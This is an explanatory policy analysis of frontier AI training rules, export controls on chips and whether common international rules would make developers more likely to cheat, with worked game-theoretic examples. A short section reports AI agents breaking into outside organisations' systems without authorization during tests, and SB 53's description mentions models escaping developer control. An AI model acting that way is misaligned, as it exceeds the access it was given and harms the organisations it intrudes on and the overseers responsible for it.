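# Whether uniform international rules for frontier AI training increase competitive rule-breaking

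## Current rules for frontier AI training and the proposals for common ones

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and the governments with authority over those companies and their markets regulate them differently. The European Union has a binding statute, and California has a narrower one. China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public. Britain relies on voluntary testing, and the United States has no federal statute on frontier models. In the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, heads of government and some of the companies began to press for common standards.

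Many supporters of common rules are concerned about competition. A developer that expects its rivals to skip a costly safety test has a reason to skip it too, and common rules might remove that reason. The opposite worry is that a developer that cheats undetected gains more when its rivals are held to a limit. The strength of each argument depends on what the rules measure, whom they bind and how much existing rules differ.

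### How regulators measure a training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer can calculate its training compute in advance. Lawmakers in the European Union and California therefore chose compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies.

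For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total this way:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards through it to find how each parameter should change takes roughly four more operations. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

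Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, FLOP.

That model exceeds the EU's compute threshold but falls well below California's. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text of the AI Act provision, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as a "systemic risk" model, a category that carries the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The example model's training compute is 2.4 times the European threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one, so its developer would have duties for this model under the EU law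 but none under the Californian law. A model of this size would reach the European threshold at about 8 trillion training tokens and the Californian one at about 83 trillion.

The two thresholds also work differently in law. Europe's is a presumption, so the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider above the line can try to show that its model is an exception. California's is part of the definition of a frontier model and allows no such exceptions. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The example model would become a Californian frontier model if its developer used another 7.6 × 10^25 operations to improve it.

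Developers do not have to rely on the formula. EU guidelines let them estimate compute from either the model's architecture or their chip use, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces two of the Commission's worked examples. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. For another that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, it gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half of the H100's nominal peak for the kind of arithmetic common in training. Someone who knows only the type of chip and the hours can therefore estimate compute fairly closely if they guess well what share of peak speed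 the chips reached.

Compute is a rough measure of danger, and both EU and California law allow for this. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. In each review, it must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the statute's purposes, which is a modest step towards a common rule.

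### What the existing rules require

The table sets out the main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | What it requires | Who checks | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Notice to the Commission; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; security for the model | European Commission | August 2, 2025 |
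| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
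| China, interim measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China, at any level of compute | Security assessment and registration of algorithms for services that can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | August 15, 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Developers that agree to testing; no statute on frontier training | Voluntary access for government evaluators | AI Security Institute | None |
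| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor of each company's choosing | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Of the current rules, Europe's apply earliest in the training process. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or expecting to meet it, and must explain how it made its estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The code of practice is optional, and Meta refused to sign it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code as one way for a provider to demonstrate compliance; providers that don't sign can use "alternative adequate means." Companies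 that sign commit to a written framework for managing systemic risks, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It targets catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, by routes such as weapons assistance or escape from its developer's control. A large developer must write a framework for handling that risk, publish it and follow it. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. This matters for frontier training because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access to it. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about any incident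 that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own responses, and the state then holds the developer to those choices. Because the law doesn't set a level of safety, two companies can comply with it while accepting very different amounts of risk. Common rules written this way may therefore not lead companies to behave alike.

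New York took a similar approach. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Other states have also taken up frontier measures, including Illinois's SB 315. China's interim measures instead apply when a service is offered to the public. They exempt research and development that never reaches the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a very large model for internal use without triggering them. In Britain, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

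None of these regimes requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. The laws that mention compute use it to determine who must notify, publish and report.

As of December 2, 2026, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without new legislation, beginning with the White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026 the administration also met with the leading companies to discuss government review of frontier models before launch, but both sides kept the details private, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks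 private* (2026). The most advanced bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

### Three meanings of a common rule

People who call for "common standards" often don't specify which legal arrangement they want. Uniform rules, in the strict sense, are the same binding requirements for frontier training in every participating jurisdiction. The most direct way to get them is for every government to enact the same text and give up the right to add to it. A minimum standard is a set of requirements that every jurisdiction must meet and may exceed. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions keep their own rules and accept compliance with each other's.

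Suppose the EU and the United States agreed on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the number in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The model from the worked example, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below it. If the threshold were a minimum standard, Europe could keep its stricter one and continue to supervise the model. If both sides had to adopt identical text, Europe would have to raise its threshold, and the model would fall outside the rules everywhere. Under mutual recognition with California, the EU would have promised to accept compliance with Californian law, which places no duty on a model of this size, so negotiators would need a special clause to keep the model covered.

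The United States is already debating whether AI rules should be identical everywhere or set a minimum. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would have come close to imposing identical rules nationwide. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on November 19 that replaces the ban with "floor preemption". This would make the federal law a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective", which an international minimum standard would also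 have to address.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her party takes control of both chambers in January, so the floor version, which is still a draft, has better prospects than it had in the summer.

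California's SB 53 also sets a small precedent for recognizing another government's rules. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as compliant. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The federal government doesn't have to accept compliance with California's rule in return, and California can withdraw this recognition if the federal rule weakens.

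### Who wants what

The strongest international demand came on September 21, 2026, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before deployment and coordinated standards among governments. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The text does not specify those thresholds and is not binding. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers.

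Only weeks earlier, Germany, Canada and Australia had joined every other G20 member, including China and Russia, in endorsing the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina. These non-binding guidelines, proposed by the United States, favour rules for each sector of the economy and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, Business Standard reported. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally at their December summit in Florida. A government can keep regulation light at home and still support an international body for extreme risks, but endorsing both is a reason not to treat either signature as a firm commitment.

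France followed on November 9 with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework, technical standards and tools for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This would give participants a shared method of measurement but not shared limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories, and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

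At the Paris meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment and added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position fits mutual recognition better than identically worded rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

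The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have preferred to talk to each other. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, published that month. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China's account of the November meeting says that Trump also favoured cooperation on "super intelligence",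 but it describes no specific safety mechanism. China's stated position is therefore closer to common rules than that of the United States, but the difference may be smaller than the speeches suggest because China has not said publicly what inspections it would accept.

Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement in the last row of the table. He called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, although its terms could later become law, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

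The Accord's first deadlines came on December 3, when officials met the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its technical controls in place, all by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories have promised to keep meeting to develop shared standards, but until those exist, the six companies can meet the January deadline with different standards.

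## What counts as competitive rule-breaking

A company that adopts a weak internal standard by the Accord's January deadline will have done what it promised, and may save time that a rival with a stricter standard spends on tests. Whether this counts as competitive rule-breaking depends on the definition, as does whether common rules would lead to more of it.

A developer or government engages in competitive rule-breaking when it breaks a rule to gain on a rival or to avoid falling behind one. The term excludes accidental breaches, such as missing a filing deadline because an employee forgot it. It also excludes legal actions, even those taken to compete, such as moving a training run to a country without a compute threshold.

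### Five ways to escape a rule

Suppose a group of countries requires an outside safety test before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. No current law requires this, but the example shows the differences between five acts that people often call cheating.

| Act | Meaning | Who does it | Is it unlawful? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Escaping a rule lawfully | Developers and their suppliers | No | A developer trains its model in a country outside the group |
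| Evasion | Breaking a rule that applies while hiding the breach | Developers, suppliers, or a government with a secret project | Yes | A developer trains at home and reports half the compute |
| Gaming | Meeting the measured requirement while defeating its purpose | Mostly developers | Often not, unless the law forbids circumvention | A developer tunes its model to pass the known test questions |
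| Under-enforcement | Choosing not to apply an agreed rule fully to one's own firms | Governments | Depends on what the agreement obliges governments to do | A regulator accepts test reports that it knows to be incomplete |
| Open withdrawal | Announcing that one will no longer follow the rule | Governments, or companies that made a voluntary promise | Not if the terms allow exit | A government leaves the group and tells the others |

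Of the five acts, only evasion is always a breach. The other four matter because a change in the rules can lead developers to switch from one act to another. For example, if a common rule left developers nowhere to relocate, some could switch from avoidance to evasion.

The five acts don't cover a company that breaks a rule openly because it has misread the law, which is a breach without evasion. That possibility is important in the largest AI case, Chinese companies' renting of American-designed chips.

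### Chinese companies and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A 2023 rule extended the restriction to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Many companies assumed it was not, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve Chinese customers.

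They had good reason to assume this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it shipped no hardware, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. In August 2026, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* still described the renting as legal.

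The law did set some limits before November. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In June 2026 it confirmed that anyone supplying advanced chips outside the United States to a company with a Chinese parent needed a license, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A supplier therefore needed a license to sell chips to a Chinese company's data center in Singapore, but the company could apparently rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner, so renting them would count as avoidance.

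BIS released a new rule on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a foreign data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to computing power above a set limit. BIS adds up the rated performance of all the chips involved, and the limit is 12 million of its units. According to National Law Review, 758 Nvidia H100s would exceed it.

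That limit is small for frontier training. At the H100 speed implied by the European Commission's worked example, about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, 757 chips would need about 312 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about eight and a half years to reach California's 10^26. A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough foreign capacity for experiments without triggering the rule, but hardly enough for a frontier run.

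The license duty falls on those who supply or hold the chips, including data center operators that had no part in importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that installed chips can need a new authorization if their use changes. The party in breach may therefore be a data center owner who wants rental income, while the developer renting the chips gains the competitive advantage. Looking for a competitive motive only in the party that broke the rule would miss that developer.

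Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licenses would lift, so the legal position in the meantime is unclear. Secretly continuing without a license after the deadline would be a much clearer case of evasion.

Whether some past conduct broke the rules is now also in dispute. BIS says that its 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. A National Law Review article describes this as a retroactive ban on selling computing power to China, which is broader than WilmerHale's account of the same passage. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for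 every part of the new rule. If BIS is right, some operators openly broke a rule for three years while believing they were complying, which doesn't fit well under either avoidance or evasion.

The rule covers only data centers outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still avoid it lawfully by renting in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article on the rule, predicts that officials will close that gap. To stop companies from getting around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places, BIS counts data centers as one if they share workloads. It also expects suppliers to check who owns a data center's customers, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by creating a subsidiary with a new name.

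Estimates of how much computing power is at stake vary. In ChinaTalk's model, remote access accounts for about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, with the latter share equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access will make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Both sets of figures are modelled because nobody publishes a register of rentals. But if ChinaTalk's estimate is even roughly right, small rentals could not replace what the rule restricts, because Chinese companies would need to rent 757 chips at each of almost 1,600 separate data centers.

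Competition is a likely motive, though nobody has shown this for each company. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The United States bars Blackwell exports to China, so the companies would have had to rent the chips or get them from smugglers. If DePue is right, four competing laboratories sought better hardware than they could lawfully buy at home. However, his analysis can't distinguish avoidance from evasion, because a model looks the same whether it was trained on rented or smuggled chips.

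This case is also limited as evidence about common rules, because one competitor's government wrote this rule to hold the other side back. BIS justifies it on national security grounds, but competition also plays a part. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese companies never agreed to the rule and get nothing in return for obeying it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would treat a limit that also bound their American rivals.

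### Chip smuggling

Smuggling is easier to classify. Exporting restricted chips to China without a license breaks US law, and smugglers usually hide what they are doing, so smuggling counts as evasion. The US Commerce and Justice Departments say prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

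The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officers in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia about Megaspeed and about servers made by Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, and the company says it never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

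In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors accuse a network of nine people of smuggling 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China and trying to send another 56, which Taiwan's Coast Guard seized in May. One defendant is an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the network's "core figure". According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, the charges against him are forgery and breach of trust. Taiwan is only now planning to align its controls with the American ones, so its prosecutors are relying on other local laws. Nvidia says it found no sign that the manager knew of the scheme.

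The accused in these cases are mostly traders and intermediaries, who can profit from smuggling whether or not they care which laboratory trains the best model, though their customers may care a great deal. To show that smuggling is competitive rule-breaking by an AI developer, prosecutors would have to trace the chips to a laboratory and show that it knew where they came from. The public accounts of these cases don't include that evidence.

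### When governments hold back

Critics accuse the Commerce Department of something close to under-enforcement. Singh reports that critics fault Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the department has not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. ChinaTalk doubts whether Commerce will enforce the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed. The department replies that its own monitoring started the Megaspeed case and that its penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold from those under the Biden administration.

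Under-enforcement in the strict sense requires an internationally agreed rule and a government that fails to enforce it against its own firms. The Megaspeed case meets neither condition, since export controls are an American rule and Megaspeed is Singaporean. The allegation would fit better if officials had been lenient with Megaspeed to protect Nvidia's sales, but delay alone doesn't prove that, because investigators also hold back when their evidence is weak.

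The same test applies to other governments. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that "tolerate evasion". Malaysia or Brazil would not be breaking a promise by ignoring an American rule it never accepted, but the same inaction would be a breach if it had signed a common standard with a duty to enforce it.

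The rule also formally ends a case of open withdrawal. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with compliance due from May 15, 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters who ignored it then were relying on a public promise, so counting them as cheats would be a serious mistake.

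### Runs just under a threshold

Rules on training itself raise different problems. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example reaches the EU threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens. Hypothetically, its developer could stop at 8.2 trillion, for a total of 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Nobody could tell from that total alone whether the developer had stopped early to avoid the rules.

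If the developer accepted a less capable model to save the cost of compliance, it avoided the rule lawfully and the threshold had part of its intended effect. If it used the outputs of a larger model to make the smaller one just as capable, it gamed the threshold. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens and reported 8.2 trillion, it evaded the rule. An inspector would need the training records to detect the false report, and tests of the finished model to identify the gaming.

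Stopping training short of the compute threshold would not guarantee that a model avoids regulation in Europe, because the Commission could still designate it. Splitting one large run into two smaller stages would not help in California, which counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward the total.

A competitive motive would be hard to establish in either place, because developers choose the size of a run for many reasons, including the price of chips and the supply of good data. A single run at 98 percent of a threshold is weak evidence that the rule influenced the developer. Many runs just below the threshold and few just above it would be much stronger evidence, but they would not show that developers had made dangerous models look safe.

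### Late and missing safety reports

A late report breaks the law only if a law set the deadline. An incident report filed on day 20 breaches SB 53's 15-day limit. A company that is equally late with something it promised under the White House Accord breaks a voluntary commitment, which isn't illegal. Scores based on voluntary commitments measure how well companies keep their promises and shouldn't be read as rates of lawbreaking.

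SB 53 makes companies harder to compare because it holds each large developer to a framework it writes itself. Suppose one company's framework promises an outside test before every release and another's promises only an internal review. If both skip the outside test to launch first, only the first company has broken California law. The company that promised more has the worse record for the same conduct. Its lawyers may well advise a vaguer framework next year, which would count as gaming.

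A company may fail to file a report because its staff were overworked or because it hurried to match a rival's launch. Internal messages would show which. Without them, an investigator could check whether the company's reports are late mainly when a competitor has just released a model. That pattern would support the competitive explanation but would not prove it in any one case.

### AI agents that break in on their own

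In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, without authorization. Such intrusions may break computer crime law and do damage, but they are not competitive rule-breaking by the developer, because nobody at the company chose them to gain an advantage over competitors.

The company's own decisions should be judged separately, so leaving the agent's act out of the count doesn't excuse the developer. If a rule required secure testing and managers knowingly ran a test in an insecure environment to save two weeks, they broke the rule before the agent did anything. If they hid the incident from an authority that was entitled to a report, that was evasion, whatever the agent's part in it. Exempting everything a model does unprompted would be a mistake, because it would reward companies for not looking closely at their tests.

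### Why more recorded breaches can mean better conduct

The cases above show why nobody can simply count breaches before and after a common rule and compare the totals. The number that appears in official records depends on three things:

recorded breaches = acts of the relevant kind × share that the law forbids × share that officials detect

Only the first term measures how much of the conduct occurs. A new rule raises the second term, often from zero, and better inspection raises the third.

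In a hypothetical example, 100 foreign data centers rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, none is clearly in breach. Afterwards, 50 stop, 30 obtain licenses and 20 continue in secret. Officials catch five of those 20. Recorded breaches have risen from zero to five, while unlicensed renting has fallen from 100 data centers to 20. If officials then double their inspections and catch ten of the same 20, recorded breaches double even though the number of data centers breaking the rule hasn't changed.

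The published enforcement figures are an unreliable measure of rule-breaking. Seventeen defendants could mean that smuggling has grown or that prosecutors are trying harder. An 18-fold rise in penalties could come from a few very large cases. The Taiwanese prosecution would not appear in a count of export-control offences, because its charges come from other laws.

A better approach is to measure the conduct itself, using a definition that stays the same when the law changes. For rented chips, the measure could be how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad without a license. That is difficult to track at present. ChinaTalk estimated in April that remote access supplied more than a third of China's compute, and in November it put the share at a fifth, using a new model. Much or all of the difference may come from the change of method, so the two figures are not good evidence that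 renting collapsed before the rule took effect.

For frontier training, the equivalent measure would be the number of runs that go ahead without the protection the rule is meant to provide, whether the developer moved abroad, gamed the test or lied. That total should include both avoidance and evasion, but they also need separate counts because they do different harm. Rivals and regulators can often see that a developer has moved a run abroad, and they can respond, but they can't respond to a run they don't know about. A common rule that prevented ten relocated runs and produced three hidden ones would reduce the total by seven but could still leave everyone less safe.

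## When a common rule makes cheating more profitable

A developer that secretly breaks a training rule gains time on its rivals. What that time is worth depends on what the rivals are doing, and a common rule changes what they are doing. The argument that common rules make cheating more profitable has four premises:

1. A developer's reward depends partly on its position relative to its rivals.
2. A common rule holds those rivals back.
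3. A secret breach therefore gains more ground than it would against rivals that were free to run ahead.
4. The expected sanction, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the loss that follows, does not rise to match.

If all four are true, some developers that would have obeyed a national rule will break a common one.

Suppose a rule delays every lab that obeys it by five months. If a lab's rivals face no rule, cheating keeps it level with them instead of five months behind. If its rivals obey the same rule, cheating puts it five months ahead instead of level. Cheating gains the lab five months in both cases, so the third premise holds only if moving from level to ahead is worth more than moving from behind to level. That is plausible if the first developer to reach some capability takes most of the market, or gives its government a military advantage that others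 cannot undo. It is less plausible if a company that falls behind loses its investors and its best staff.

### Cheating to get ahead and cheating to keep up

A lab may cheat because it expects its rivals to comply and wants the lead, or because it expects them to cheat and doesn't want to be the only one held back. If labs expect each other to follow a common rule, the rule strengthens the first motive, because cheating would now put a lab ahead, and weakens the second. The rule doesn't weaken the second motive if no lab expects the others to comply.

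Most of the direct evidence from AI concerns labs' fear of falling behind competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledge that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the petition's wording.

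These employees say they would accept a limit if others did too. That matters, but the rule doesn't exist yet, and most of them would have no say in whether their employer obeyed it. We also can't judge from the petition how strong the motive to cheat would be once everyone else had slowed down, because nobody would admit to that motive in a public letter.

### A worked example in months of delay

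This example uses invented numbers to show what drives the result. Suppose jurisdictions A and B each have one lab. Obeying A's rule delays a lab by 2 months, and obeying B's delays it by 8. Moving a training run to the other jurisdiction adds 3 months. The expected sanction for cheating is equivalent to a 6-month delay, such as a one-in-four chance of a penalty as bad as a 24-month delay. A lab that cheats skips all the required precautions, and each lab chooses whichever option sets it back least.

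| Rules in force | Lab | Obey at home | Move and obey there | Cheat at home | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's costs 2, B's costs 8 | A's lab | 2 | 11 | 6 | Obey |
| A's costs 2, B's costs 8 | B's lab | 8 | 5 | 6 | Move |
| Common rule of 8 | Either lab | 8 | 11 | 6 | Cheat |
| Common rule of 5 | Either lab | 5 | 8 | 6 | Obey |

Under differing rules, B's lab moves to A, losing 3 months to the move and 2 to A's rule. Nobody cheats, but both runs now follow A's rule and get only 2 months' worth of precautions.

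If A adopts B's rule, the lab gains nothing by moving, because it would face the same requirement on arrival. Cheating costs 6 and obeying costs 8, so both labs cheat and neither run gets any precautions. Under differing rules, only one lab avoided the requirement, and it did so lawfully. A common rule of 5 also removes the benefit of moving, but both labs obey it, and each takes more precautions than it did under differing rules.

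Under a uniform rule, a lab can't lawfully escape by moving, so it cheats if it would lose more time by complying than it expects to lose to the penalty. Governments could keep the 8-month rule and get both labs to obey it by raising the chance of the 24-month penalty from a quarter to more than a third. Labs may also cheat when rules differ. If moving took 5 months instead of 3, B's lab would lose 7 months by leaving but expect to lose only 6 by cheating at home, so it would cheat even without a common rule.

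So far the labs have had no reason to care about each other. Now suppose that each month of lead over a rival is worth a further 0.25 months to the lab that holds it. If the rival obeys a common rule, a lab that cheats saves the cost of the rule and also gains a lead of the same length, so its total gain is 1.25 times the cost. It obeys only if that gain is no larger than the expected sanction:

strictest rule obeyed = expected sanction ÷ (1 + value of a month's lead) = 6 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8 months

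The common rule of 5 now fails, because a lab that breaks it gains 6.25 months, more than the expected sanction of 6. Under the original differing rules, B's lab would still move rather than cheat. Cheating at home would put it only 2 months ahead of A's lab, a lead worth half a month, so after the sanction it would be 5.5 months worse off, compared with 5 if it moved. In this case a common rule does increase competitive cheating, since with the same labs and the same sanction it leads to a breach that the differing rules did not.

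The size of the effect depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. If a month's lead were worth an extra month, labs would not obey any rule stricter than 3 months. The same would happen if a lab valued its lead over each of four rivals at 0.25, although a lead over the fourth-best rival is probably worth less than a lead over the closest one.

Fear of falling behind can be added in the same way. Suppose a lab loses 0.5 for each month it is behind a rival. A lab sure its rival will comply still obeys rules of up to 4.8 months, but a lab sure its rival will cheat obeys only up to 6 ÷ 1.5, or 4 months. If the common rule falls between those two figures, whether each lab obeys depends on what it believes the other will do. The next table keeps the common rule at 4.5 months and changes only how likely the lab thinks its rival is to obey.

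| Chance that the rival obeys | Delay saved by cheating | Expected value of the lead | Expected cost of falling behind, avoided | Total gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.50 | 0.23 | 1.80 | 6.53 |
| 90 percent | 4.50 | 1.01 | 0.23 | 5.74 |

When the lab distrusts its rival, it gains 6.53 months by cheating, so it cheats. When it trusts its rival, the expected value of getting ahead is more than four times as large, as the argument claims, but the part of the gain that comes from fear falls by a larger amount. The total gain drops below 6 months, so the lab obeys the rule.

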